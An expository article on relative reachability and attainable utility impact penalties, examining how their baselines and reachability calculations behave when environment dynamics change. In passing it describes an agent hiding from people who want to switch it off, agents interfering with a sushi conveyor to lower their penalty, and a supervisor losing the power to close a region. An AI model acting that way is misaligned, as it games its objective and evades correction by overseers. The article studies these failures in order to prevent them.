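# Reachability-based impact penalties and their baselines when the environment's dynamics change

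## How impact penalties work, and what it means for the dynamics to change

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent's action changes the world from a reference state, called the baseline. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to maximise its reward, a number that the designers attach to what it does. Writing a reward for the task itself is the easier part. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the designer also has to specify what should stay as it is, and that this list is open-ended. An agent that maximises an incomplete reward has no reason to preserve what the reward omits, and the damage it does while pursuing the task is called a side effect.

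*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that show what a penalty has to achieve. In one, an agent must get from A to B as quickly as possible, and it will break a vase if it walks straight along the shortest path. In the other, the agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but the agent can avoid the vase by taking a slightly longer route. If the agent were forbidden from ever making its starting state unreachable, it would never make the omelette, however large the reward. A penalty can deter the agent from breaking the vase to save a little time, yet still let it break the eggs when the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

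*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) argues for measuring impact by lost options, rather than by how much has moved, because designers get rewards wrong and need to be able to correct them later. Fixing the reward is useless if the robot has already wrecked the equipment that the corrected task needs. An agent that keeps many options open will probably keep the one that matters, even if nobody yet knows which one that is. Victoria Krakovna also described the vase in terms of lost options on the podcast AXRP, saying that once it breaks, every state of the world with an intact vase is out of reach.

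### The penalised reward

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, each a full description of the world at one time step; a set of actions $A$; a reward $r$; a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes reward worth less the later it comes; and a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the rule that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and action $a$. One of the actions is the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. With a penalty, the agent receives at each step

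$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the one falls short of or departs from the other, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. Most proposals in the literature fit this mould, so a designer can choose the baseline, the measure and the weight separately.

Both penalties discussed here build $d$ out of what the agent could still do. For relative reachability (RR), the building block is the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

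$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of its own. In words: how surely, and how soon, the best policy gets there. If mending a vase takes ten steps and always works, then with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the intact vase has reachability $0.99^{10}$, about 0.90. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the time drops out, and reachability is just the probability that the best policy ever arrives. The same quantity has a step-by-step form,

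$$R(x; y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, a)\, R(z; y) \quad (x \neq y), \qquad R(y;y) = 1,$$

and this form matters for everything to do with changing dynamics, because the transition function $p$ sits in the middle of it.

RR then compares the present state with the baseline over all possible target states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

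The penalty is the average, over all states, of how much harder each state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, ignoring any increases in reachability.

The averaging is there for a reason. A cruder measure, one minus the reachability of the baseline state itself, jumps to its maximum at the first irreversible act. Take a room with three vases that nobody can mend, and ignore everything except which of them are whole. That makes eight states, and from the undamaged room the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase leaves four within reach, so RR is 0.5; breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three 0.875. The cruder measure gives 1 every time, and an agent that has broken one vase might as well break the rest. (This is arithmetic from the definitions, not an experiment. It also shows that RR charges much more for the first vase than for the third.)

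Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty that Turner and colleagues propose, replaces target states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and from then on did its best for $R_i$. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op,

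$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|, \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing),$$

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)} \cdot \text{PENALTY}(s,a).$$

The penalty adds up how much the action raises or lowers the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing (the no-op). Because the size of the auxiliary values is arbitrary, the penalty is divided by a scale, which is the agent's total ability under the no-op. The result is multiplied by $\lambda$, which has the same role as $\beta$. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 4 and 6 after a no-op and 5 and 3 after some action. The penalty is $1 + 3 = 4$ and the scale is 10, so the default setting in *Conservative Agency*, $\lambda = 0.67$, reduces the action's reward by about 0.27.

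The auxiliary goals need not resemble the designers' real one. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and in one of their tests as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. They argue for penalising gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that expects to be switched off if it does nothing would increase its abilities by hiding from the people who want to correct it, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover this.

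RR is close to a special case of AUP with one auxiliary reward per state and only the losses counted. Researchers designed this general form of penalty for small tabular problems, but it has since been used in other settings. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) still sum absolute differences from a cautious default action, but they compute the differences from the scores of overseers, such as small language models reviewing a larger model's code.

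What remains is the state to compare with. The literature mainly uses three:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent was first deployed.
- The initial inaction baseline is the state that would exist now had the agent done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist now had the agent done nothing in place of its last action only.

AUP as written above uses the stepwise baseline, because it compares each action with a no-op taken from the same state. RR can use any of the three baselines. Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world came to suit people. In their reading, the starting-state baseline assumes that things were in good order when the agent arrived, initial inaction assumes that the processes then under way lead somewhere good, and stepwise inaction assumes that people and processes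 keep readjusting to what the agent does. None of these assumptions addresses a world whose rules change.

### A moving world is not a changing rule

In the early papers, a "dynamic" environment is one whose state can change without the agent's intervention, while the rules governing those changes stay the same. One of the test worlds of Krakovna and colleagues is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, until a customer eats it at the end. The world changes irreversibly even if the agent stands still, but the belt follows the same rule at every step.

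Drift is a change over time in the transition function itself, as when the belt starts running backwards or a door that used to open from both sides now opens from one. Formally, a series of transition functions replaces the single $p$. For abrupt drift, *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) uses a list of transition functions with switching times, so that $P_i$ holds from just after time $T_{i-1}$ until $T_i$, and lets the reward switch in the same way. For gradual drift, *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) uses a hidden parameter $\omega_t$ that varies over time and gives a slightly different transition function $p_{\omega_t}$ at each step.

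The classic work on impact penalties treats the dynamics as fixed. Krakovna and colleagues define RR for a single fixed transition function $p$. Turner and colleagues do the same for AUP, and their proof that the agent's learning converges also assumes fixed dynamics. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, restate both measures and the baselines in a common notation, again with a single transition function. Lindner and colleagues discuss "environment dynamics", but they mean worlds with a fixed transition function that are so chaotic that any small action changes everything.

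Whether a change counts as drift depends on what the state includes. If the state includes the date, a rule that changes on a known schedule becomes a fixed rule over a larger set of states, and sometimes it is right to model it that way. *POLAR* (2026), a system for vetting the tool calls of language-model agents, has a class of actions that count as reversible only while some bound holds in the resulting state. A refund that a shop grants within thirty days would fit that description. If the agent's state includes the days left, the closing of the window is not drift, but a change to the shop's refund policy is drift if the state does not include the policy.

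The trick has two drawbacks, though. The designer must know the schedule, and the meaning of the penalty shifts unintentionally during a run, because a state with a past date can no longer be reached from anywhere. Halfway through a run, about half of the dated states lie in the past, so when RR is averaged over all of them, the penalty for a lasting loss is roughly half what it would have been at the start.

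### Kinds of drift

Routes can close (a bridge washes out), open (a repair service comes to town), or alternate between the two (a tidal causeway floods and dries twice a day). A penalty calculated from today's rule is too low if routes are closing and too high if they are opening. If they alternate, the penalty is too low at some times and too high at others, and the actual loss is a delay. Discounted reachability can account for that delay, but only if the calculation includes the fact that the causeway will dry out again.

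The pace of the change also matters. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) lists both abrupt and gradual changes in the transition rule, separately from changes in the reward. Undiscounted reachability can miss gradual changes. Suppose an agent crosses a failing bridge with probability $q$ at each attempt and can always try again. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the far side has reachability 1 for every $q$ above zero, because the agent eventually gets across, and reachability drops to 0 only when the bridge is gone. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, reachability is about 0.99 at $q = 0.9$, 0.91 at $q = 0.1$ and 0.50 at $q = 0.01$. Discounted reachability therefore falls as the bridge decays, while there is still time to turn back.

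Weather, other people and suppliers can change an environment's dynamics, but so can the agent's own actions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) stresses that whether a computer action can be undone depends on the recovery mechanisms available. For example, a private file edit is recoverable if a saved copy exists. An agent that deletes old backups to free disk space has therefore made later edits harder to undo, even though it hasn't changed any working files.

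Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, describe a subtler case, in which the options belong to a human supervisor and the change comes from a group of agents getting better at their jobs. In their imagined delivery system, planners issue routes, checkers verify them, and dispatchers send out vehicles. At first the supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Later the checkers keep verified routes for reuse, and repair agents restore broken relays. Deliveries get faster and no agent exceeds its permissions, but withholding routes no longer closes a region.

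The cause of the change affects whether the agent should be penalized. If the agent's action changed the rule, the change is itself a side effect, and the penalty should include it. If something else changed the rule, the agent isn't responsible for the change, although it may have been careless about which state it was in when the change happened.

Finally, drift differs in how much the agent knows about it. With a tide table, the agent can predict changes to the causeway. Other changes come without warning, and the agent learns of them afterwards or not at all. *NS-Gym* (2025), a simulation framework for changing environments, runs the same rule change both with and without notifying the agent. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes the hardest case, in which part of the environment changes but every observation keeps exactly the same probability under the agent's usual behaviour.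 For example, a robot that never uses the back door will not notice that it has been bricked up. This hardly matters for ordinary task learning, but it is a central problem for a reachability penalty, which sums over all the places the agent could go, most of which it never visits.

### Two ways to fail

A penalty is too weak if it doesn't apply to lasting losses. It is paralysing if it penalises harmless acts, so that the agent stands idle or gives up a task it should have done. One small example can produce both failures. A robot stands in room A and gets a reward of 3 for fetching something from room B. We compare crossing with staying put, using undiscounted RR with $\beta = 10$ and only the two rooms as states.

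Today the door between the rooms opens from both sides. Each room is reachable from the other, so RR for crossing is 0 and the robot crosses. Tonight the door will lock permanently against anyone returning from B. Under tonight's rule, room A is unreachable from B, and the same formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5$. The robot should have received a penalty of 5 and stayed where it was, but it received no penalty.

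In the reverse case, the door lets nobody back today, but tomorrow a locksmith makes it open both ways. Using today's rule, the formula gives a penalty of 5 for a crossing with a reward of 3, so the robot refuses the errand, even though it would only have had to wait overnight to return. Changing $\beta$ does not fix both cases. In the first, the penalty is zero, so no weight, however large, stops the robot. A weight low enough to permit the crossing in the second also reduces the penalty for every other loss.

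Lindner and colleagues find a similar pair of failures in chaotic environments, where the agent either does not act at all or, with a lower penalty weight, is not properly restrained. There is little evidence on drift itself. The closest to a direct test is in an appendix by Overman and Bayati, who ran AUP with a fixed weight through a cycle of seasons in a gridworld (a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time). There, the number of animals on each square changes, but the agent can retrace its steps all year. In related later work from 2026, Han and Boyle cite AUP and call for theory on when a supervisor's options survive as a system grows. They propose studies but report no experiment. There seems to be no published trial in which a route closes for good, or opens, while an RR or AUP agent is operating.

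## Choosing the dynamics under which reachability is computed

In the example where the door locks tonight, the penalty for the same crossing was 0 or 5, depending on whether the formula used today's rule or tonight's. The definition of relative reachability leaves this choice open because Krakovna and colleagues wrote it for a world with a single transition function. Frozen reachability treats today's transition function as permanent, so it needs only a model of the present. Forward-looking reachability uses the transition functions expected at each future step, which requires a forecast. A cautious designer can also compute reachability under every rule in some range and guard against the worst of them, but this requires some limit on how far the rule can change.

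### From one transition function to a series

Write $p_t$ for the transition function that holds at step $t$. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this notation for worlds whose rule changes, and they give the name "snapshot" to the fixed world in which $p_t$ holds for ever. Frozen reachability is reachability in today's snapshot:

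$$\hat R_t(x; y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_z p_t(z \mid x, a)\, \hat R_t(z; y) \quad (x \neq y), \qquad \hat R_t(y;y) = 1.$$

Forward-looking reachability has almost the same form:

$$R_t(x; y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_z p_t(z \mid x, a)\, R_{t+1}(z; y) \quad (x \neq y), \qquad R_t(y;y) = 1.$$

The two calculations differ only in the rightmost subscript. After the first step, the frozen calculation keeps using $p_t$, while the forward-looking one uses $p_{t+1}$, then $p_{t+2}$, and so on. The same choice arises in AUP, where the auxiliary values can be computed under the current dynamics or under the changing sequence. Under the changing sequence, an action's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value, at step $t+1$, of the state it leads to.

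Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out that when the dynamics change, the best policy may depend on the time as well as the state. In a fixed environment, an agent loses nothing by looking only at its current state. In a changing one, a robot at the same spot may do best to take the ford in the morning and the bridge in the afternoon. The maximum in $R_t$ therefore has to range over policies that can depend on time.

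The recursion also needs a starting point. If the run ends at step $T$, the designer sets $R_T(x;y)$ to 1 where $x = y$ and to 0 elsewhere, then works backwards. If there is no last step, the designer can, for example, assume that the last rule in the forecast stays in force, which means using frozen reachability at the end of the forecast. Either way, each backward step needs only the table for the step after it. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) gives a similar result for continuous systems in control engineering. Its method replaces an earlier one that added time as an extra dimension of the state, and it takes little more computation than the calculation for a fixed system.

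Some recent work on undoing actions still treats the dynamics as fixed. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without environment resets, divides states into recoverable ones and absorbing ones, from which no permitted sequence of actions leads back to the starting conditions. The chance of entering an absorbing state may vary from step to step, but the division is fixed. Under drift, a state can change class while the agent is in it. The recovery declarations in *Can You Undo It?* handle this better because they tie reversibility to the recovery mechanisms that the deployment supplies. However, the classifier does not run those mechanisms, so if somebody switches off the backups, the declaration presumably stays wrong until it is updated.

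### A river crossing

A robot is on the home bank of a river and can always cross from there to the far bank. The two banks are the only targets, and there is no discount. The baseline is stepwise inaction, in which the robot stays at home for this step. From home, both banks have reachability 1. The far bank also has reachability 1 from itself, so the penalty for crossing is half the difference between 1 and the reachability of home from the far bank.

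Suppose the way back is open now but closes for good with probability 0.05 a step. Under today's rule the robot can certainly return, so the frozen penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$. In fact there is a 0.05 chance that the way back closes before the robot can first use it. The best it can do is turn round at once, which works with probability 0.95, and the forward-looking penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.95) = 0.025$. (A robot that stays across the river to work runs a larger risk, and charging for that is a separate problem.)

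Now suppose the way back is shut but has a 0.05 probability of reopening permanently at each step. Home is out of reach under today's rule, so the frozen penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5$. The probability that the way is still shut is about 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.006 after 100, and it tends to zero. A robot that waits therefore gets home with probability 1, so the forward-looking penalty is 0.

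With the weight of 10 and the reward of 3 from the door example, the frozen penalty prevents the errand when the way back is going to reopen, as it did with the locksmith, while the forward-looking penalty allows it. When the way back may close, the robot crosses under either calculation, because even the forward-looking penalty is only 0.25. The robot would refuse only if the chance of closing were above 0.6 per step. All these figures, and those below for the same river, are calculations from the definitions, and nobody seems to have run the experiment.

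### The clock, the regime and the targets

A random closure does not fit a single known series $p_t$. The usual way to handle it is to put the regime, here "open" or "shut", into the state. If $m$ is the present regime and $P(m' \mid m)$ is the chance that the next one is $m'$, whatever the agent does, then

$$R(x, m; y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_{z,\, m'} p_m(z \mid x, a)\, P(m' \mid m)\, R(z, m'; y) \quad (x \neq y), \qquad R(y, m; y) = 1.$$

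When each state is a pair of a place and a regime, one fixed transition rule covers all the regimes, so the original definition applies again. If the dynamics change on a timetable, each state pairs a place with the time instead.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson accept this equivalence but warn that it is less helpful than it looks. An agent can return to a place it has left, but it cannot return to an earlier time or try out a later one in advance. The entries for future dates must therefore be forecast. Learning them from data raises its own difficulties.

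When the same conditions recur, adding the current regime to the state gives a much smaller model than adding the time step. With two banks, two regimes give four states, while 100 time steps give 200. For a tidal causeway, it is enough to add the hour within the tidal cycle. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* separates changes that the agent can observe from hidden change points. If the regime is hidden, the state must instead include the agent's probability for each regime, which makes reachability considerably harder to compute.

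As the earlier date example showed, averaging RR over dated states shrinks the penalty for a permanent loss as the run goes on. With two places and 100 steps there are 200 targets, because "home at step 30" and "home at step 31" count as different places. An action that permanently cuts off one place at step $t$ removes about $100 - t$ targets, so the penalty is about $(100-t)/200$. For the same loss, that is 1/2 at the start, 1/4 at step 50 and 1/20 at step 90. Dated targets also penalize harmless moves slightly. A robot that crosses an open bridge cannot be at home one step later, as it could have been had it stayed, so it incurs a penalty of 1/200 for a move it can reverse immediately.

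Regimes cause the same problem. Once a river has closed for good, "home while open" and "far bank while open" can't be reached from either bank. They add nothing to the sum but still count toward the number of states it is divided by, so the penalty for crossing such a river is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

The remedy is to define each target as "this place at any time" or "this place in any regime". The sum then runs over places, and a place counts as reached no matter when the agent arrives. The recursion above already does this, since its target is $y$ and not a pair. Control theory has long distinguished the two kinds of target. *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2009) treats reaching a region at the final time and reaching it at some earlier time as separate problems. In *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*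 (2025), a target is a set of state-and-time pairs, and the system succeeds if it enters the set at any time before the deadline. In that notation, "home at any time" is the set of all pairs whose place is home.

Sometimes people do care when a state is reached, as with being at the station when the nine o'clock train leaves. A dated target is appropriate in such cases, but the designer should add it deliberately and remove it from the average once the train has left.

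### The discount and how long people can wait

Without a discount, the penalty for crossing the reopening river is 0. This seems sensible when the average wait is 20 steps, but as with the failing bridge, the penalty would also be 0 if the chance of reopening were one in a million per step. In a world where every closed route eventually reopens and nothing else is irreversible, every place has reachability 1 from every other, so undiscounted RR is 0 for every action, and changing $\beta$ cannot fix this.

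A discount gives the wait a price. The robot gets home after exactly $n$ steps with probability $0.05 \times 0.95^{n-1}$. Averaging $\gamma_r^n$ over these possibilities gives a reachability of $0.05\gamma_r/(1 - 0.95\gamma_r)$. If $q$ stands for the chance of reopening, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma_r}{(1-\gamma_r) + q\gamma_r}.$$

The table shows the result with $q = 0.05$, next to the case of the river that closes with the same probability.

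| Discount $\gamma_r$ | Way back closing: frozen | Way back closing: forward-looking | Way back reopening: frozen | Way back reopening: forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.5 | 0.345 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.084 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first column of penalties shows a drawback of discounting. Under today's rule, that crossing is fully reversible, yet at $\gamma_r = 0.9$ it carries a penalty of 0.05 because getting home takes a step. Krakovna and colleagues note this property of discounted reachability. With $\beta = 10$, the scaled penalty for this harmless crossing is 0.5, which could be enough to deter the robot from a minor errand. Undiscounted reachability avoids this. Combined with the initial inaction baseline, it was among the best performers across Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, which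 had fixed rules and no routes that closed and reopened.

A designer can choose the discount $\gamma_r$ by considering how long people can wait for a task to be done. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, where each task is to reach some goal state, and interprets the discount factor as the probability of continuing for another step. Under this interpretation, $\gamma_r^n$ is the probability that a task is still worth doing after a delay of $n$ steps. A task remains worth doing for $1/(1-\gamma_r)$ steps on average, so discounts of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to people who can wait about 10, 100 and 1,000 steps.

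The discount can then be set by asking how long people can wait. Suppose a step lasts a minute and people can wait about a day. Then $1 - \gamma_r$ is 1/1440 and $\gamma_r$ is about 0.9993. If the river reopens after 20 minutes on average, the forward-looking penalty for crossing is about 0.007. If it reopens after a week on average, the penalty is about 0.44, close to the 0.5 for a permanent loss. That seems right, since a week's closure is nearly as bad as a permanent one for people who can wait only about a day.

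The formula also shows that the discount and the speed of drift affect the penalty through the ratio of $q$ to $1 - \gamma_r$, which is the ratio of people's patience to the average closure. When patience and the average closure are about equal, the penalty is about half its maximum (0.256 at $\gamma_r = 0.95$, where both are 20 steps). When closures are far longer than anyone can wait, the forward-looking penalty approaches the frozen one, and the forecast adds little. When closures are much shorter than people can wait, the frozen penalty is badly wrong. Choosing the discount to suit the drift would be a mistake, because raising $\gamma_r$ when the river is slow to reopen only keeps the penalty from reflecting the wait.

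One discount may not suit every target, because people can wait longer for an archive than for a first-aid cabinet. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each target state its own weight, which captures how much it matters but not how urgently people need it. Since the formula computes reachability separately for each target, a designer could also give each its own discount. The same reopening route would then lead to a much larger penalty for the cabinet, with a discount of 0.9, than for the archive, with a discount of 0.999.

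### How far the frozen penalty can be wrong

A designer who lacks a forecast will use frozen reachability and will want to know how large the error can be. Take one target $s$. Let $e'_s$ be the error in its reachability from the baseline state, meaning the computed value minus the true one, and let $e_s$ be the error from the present state. RR uses the gap between the two reachabilities, so the error in the gap is $e'_s - e_s$. RR then replaces negative gaps by zero, and this step can never push two numbers further apart. Averaging over targets gives

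$$\big|\hat d_{RR} - d_{RR}\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \big|e'_s - e_s\big|.$$

This bound is derived here from the definition of RR, and it is exact in the river example where the way back may close. There, frozen reachability is correct from the home bank but 0.05 too high for the trip home from the far bank. The bound is half of that, 0.025, which equals the actual error.

The bound depends on the difference between the two errors, not their size. If a landslide is about to cut off a village that the robot can now reach equally well from either bank, frozen reachability is wrong by 1 in both branches, but the penalty is still right. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) makes a similar observation about comparing a new policy with an old one: mistakes in the model often affect both alike and so have little effect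 on the difference. A designer with limited time should therefore forecast the routes that are open from only one branch, and can ignore much of the drift elsewhere.

However, subtraction cancels drift only when the drift changes both reachabilities by the same amount, and drift often multiplies them by a common factor instead. If storms halve the chance of completing every journey, a target with reachability 0.9 from the baseline and 0.5 from the present state drops to 0.45 and 0.25. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, so the frozen penalty for this target is twice what it should be, even though the storms halve reachability in both branches.

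The same argument bounds the error in AUP's sum of absolute differences, but AUP also divides that sum by a scale, which drift can change. In the earlier example with two auxiliary goals, the penalty was about 0.27. If drift lowers all four auxiliary values by 2, the differences still add up to 4, but the scale falls from 10 to 6 and the penalty rises to about 0.45. A general worsening of conditions therefore makes an AUP agent more cautious, even when its action has no greater effect.

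For gradual drift, the size of the individual errors depends on the discount as well. Lecarpentier and Rachelson bound how far the value of a fixed policy can differ between two snapshots. Their bound grows in proportion to the time between the snapshots and to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Frozen reachability faces a harder comparison, because the true rule keeps moving while the agent travels. Suppose that at each step no more than a share $\delta$ of the probability in any transition shifts elsewhere. After $k$ steps the rule can be off by $k\delta$, and adding up the discounted consequences gives an error in reachability of at most

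$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma_r^{k+1}\, k\delta = \frac{\delta\gamma_r^2}{(1-\gamma_r)^2}.$$

At $\gamma_r = 0.9$ this bound is $81\delta$, and at 0.99 it is about $9{,}800\delta$. To guarantee an error below 0.05, the drift must stay under about 0.0006 a step in the first case and 0.000005 in the second. Few real environments will come near these worst cases. Under this bound, if people can wait ten times as long, the drift has to be about a hundred times slower before the designer can safely ignore it.

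### Guarding against a range of dynamics

Forecasts can be wrong, so a designer may not want to rely on just one. Lecarpentier and Rachelson plan for the worst case, though with ordinary rewards. They assume a known limit on how much the dynamics can change in one step, so the range of possible dynamics widens the further ahead the agent plans. Their planner searches several moves ahead and assumes the least favourable dynamics in that range after each of its own moves.

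Their experiment compares all three approaches, although with a task reward and no impact penalty. An agent starts between two goals that each give a reward of 1, with holes along the way that give a reward of -1. The goal on the right is closer. At first every move succeeds, but a setting that the experimenters vary determines whether the left bridge, the right bridge or both become slippery over time. The planner that used today's snapshot always set off to the right, so it did well when only the left bridge deteriorated and badly when only the right one did. The cautious planner always set off to the left, and its results varied less. A third planner knew the true future rule but maximised the average over all runs, so it did worse on average than the cautious planner in the worst 5% of runs. The cautious planner's search also needs exponentially more computation as the number of moves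 it looks ahead increases.

Applying this to an impact penalty takes some care, because the penalty is a difference between two branches, and taking the worst case for each branch separately can penalize the robot for doing nothing. Suppose the reachability of every target from the robot's present state is between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on which rule in the range is true. For the no-op, both branches contain the same state, so the true penalty is 0 under every rule in the range. But taking the highest value for the baseline and the lowest for the state after the action gives $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, which becomes a penalty of 3 when multiplied by $\beta = 10$.

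The penalty can even make the robot prefer acting to staying idle, although only acting can reduce its options. Suppose an action leads to a state from which every target has a reachability of exactly 0.8. Its penalty is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, less than that of the no-op.

The answer is to choose one rule, apply it to both branches, and only then look for the worst case:

$$d_{\mathcal P}(s_t; s'_t) = \max_{p \in \mathcal P}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R_p(s'_t; s) - R_p(s_t; s),\, 0\big),$$

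where $\mathcal P$ is the range of rules and $R_p$ is reachability under the rule $p$, which may itself be a series that changes over time. The no-op now costs 0 and the action 0.1, so doing nothing is the cheaper option again.

Petrik and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to guarantee that a new policy would be no worse than the one in use. The standard test compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case, and they point out that even the old policy can fail when tested against itself. In their example, the new policy earns 11 under one rule and −9 under another, while the old one earns 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 under either rule, but the standard test rejects it because it compares −9 with 10.

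They minimise over the difference, as in the formula above. They prove that finding the worst rule for the difference is NP-hard even when both policies are given, so in practice no known method is fast on all large problems. They avoid this difficulty by treating the results of the old policy's actions as known exactly. That shortcut works poorly for RR, because reachability from the baseline state depends on the best route from there, and not just on what happens when the agent does nothing. For a small number of regimes, though, the designer can compute RR under each one and take the largest value.

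The wider the range, the more cautious the robot is. If the drift has no real limit, a robot that plans for the worst case does almost nothing. For the river that may close, the penalty is half the chance of closing. If the designer can say only that this chance is between 0 and 1, the worst case is 0.5, and with $\beta = 10$ the robot refuses every errand worth less than 5. If the designer knows that the chance is at most 0.1, the worst case is 0.05 and nearly all the errands go ahead.

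Chance raises a similar issue. In an appendix to the paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues argue that in a random world the agent's effects should be compared with a single alternative course of events in which chance falls the same way, rather than with an average over all of them. Suppose a storm tonight will wash out either the north road or the south road to a village, with equal probability, and each bank of a river connects to only one of the roads. Averaged over both outcomes, the village has reachability 0.5 from either bank, so crossing the river adds no penalty for the village. Compared outcome by outcome, crossing loses the village half the time and gains it half the time. Since RR ignores gains, the village now adds 0.5 to the sum. Comparing outcome by outcome detects the loss of a particular option, but it also penalises an agent for bad luck it could not foresee. Krakovna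 and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how to hold chance fixed outside a simulator.

The designer also has to decide how much the agent will know later. The formula for $d_{\mathcal P}$ lets the agent choose its best route separately under each rule, as though it will find out in time which rule holds. For example, a robot that crosses a river might have two ferries back, one of which will be cancelled. If the robot learns which one before it has to choose, the reachability of home is 1 in either case and the penalty for crossing is 0. If it must choose without knowing and gets only one try, any fixed choice fails in the worst case and the penalty is 0.5. Tossing a coin gives it an even chance whichever ferry is cancelled, which lowers the penalty to 0.25. Petrik and colleagues likewise found that the best guarantee can require a randomised policy. Telling the robot which ferry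 is cancelled would lower the true penalty more than any refinement of the formula would.

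## Choosing the baseline and deciding which changes count

Even with a perfect forecast of the dynamics, an impact penalty needs a rule for which losses should count against the agent. A bridge may collapse because the agent drove a lorry over it, or because of a flood that would have come anyway. In RR and AUP, the baseline determines which losses count. Under the starting-state baseline, every loss since deployment counts, whatever caused it. Under the initial inaction baseline, a loss counts only if it would not have happened without the agent, and it counts at every step while the difference lasts. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, only the difference made by the latest action counts, and it counts once.

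### Comparing with the starting state

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in small gridworlds, including the sushi restaurant with the conveyor belt. There, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which it can do by two routes of equal length. One route leaves the belt alone, and the other passes through the dish's square and takes the dish off the belt, so the customer never eats it. Taking the second route is interference, meaning that the agent prevents a change it did not cause, only to lower its penalty.

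The agents used tabular Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action eventually brings in each state and stores these estimates in a table. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. For every penalty, the experimenters tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. They averaged results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 is optimal performance and 0 is the unwanted behaviour.

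An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no particular reason to touch the dish. RR with the starting-state baseline scored 0, even with the most favourable weight. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, every state that contains it is unreachable, and under this baseline all those losses count against the agent. In both inaction baselines the customer also eats the sushi, so the losses cancel, and RR came close to the optimum.

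The cruder measure, one minus the reachability of the baseline state itself, did not cause interference here. The belt only runs one way, so the agent can never get back to the starting state. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum of 1 and did not affect the agent's choice of route. As a made-up example, suppose there are 100 target states, of which 40 become unreachable if the customer eats the sushi and 10 if the agent takes it off the belt. RR is 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the agent lowers its penalty by interfering, while the cruder measure is 1 in both. This is hardly an advantage of the cruder measure. In another test world, where the agent has to push a box out of its way, the same insensitivity made the measure fail with all three baselines, because the agent pushed the box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it.

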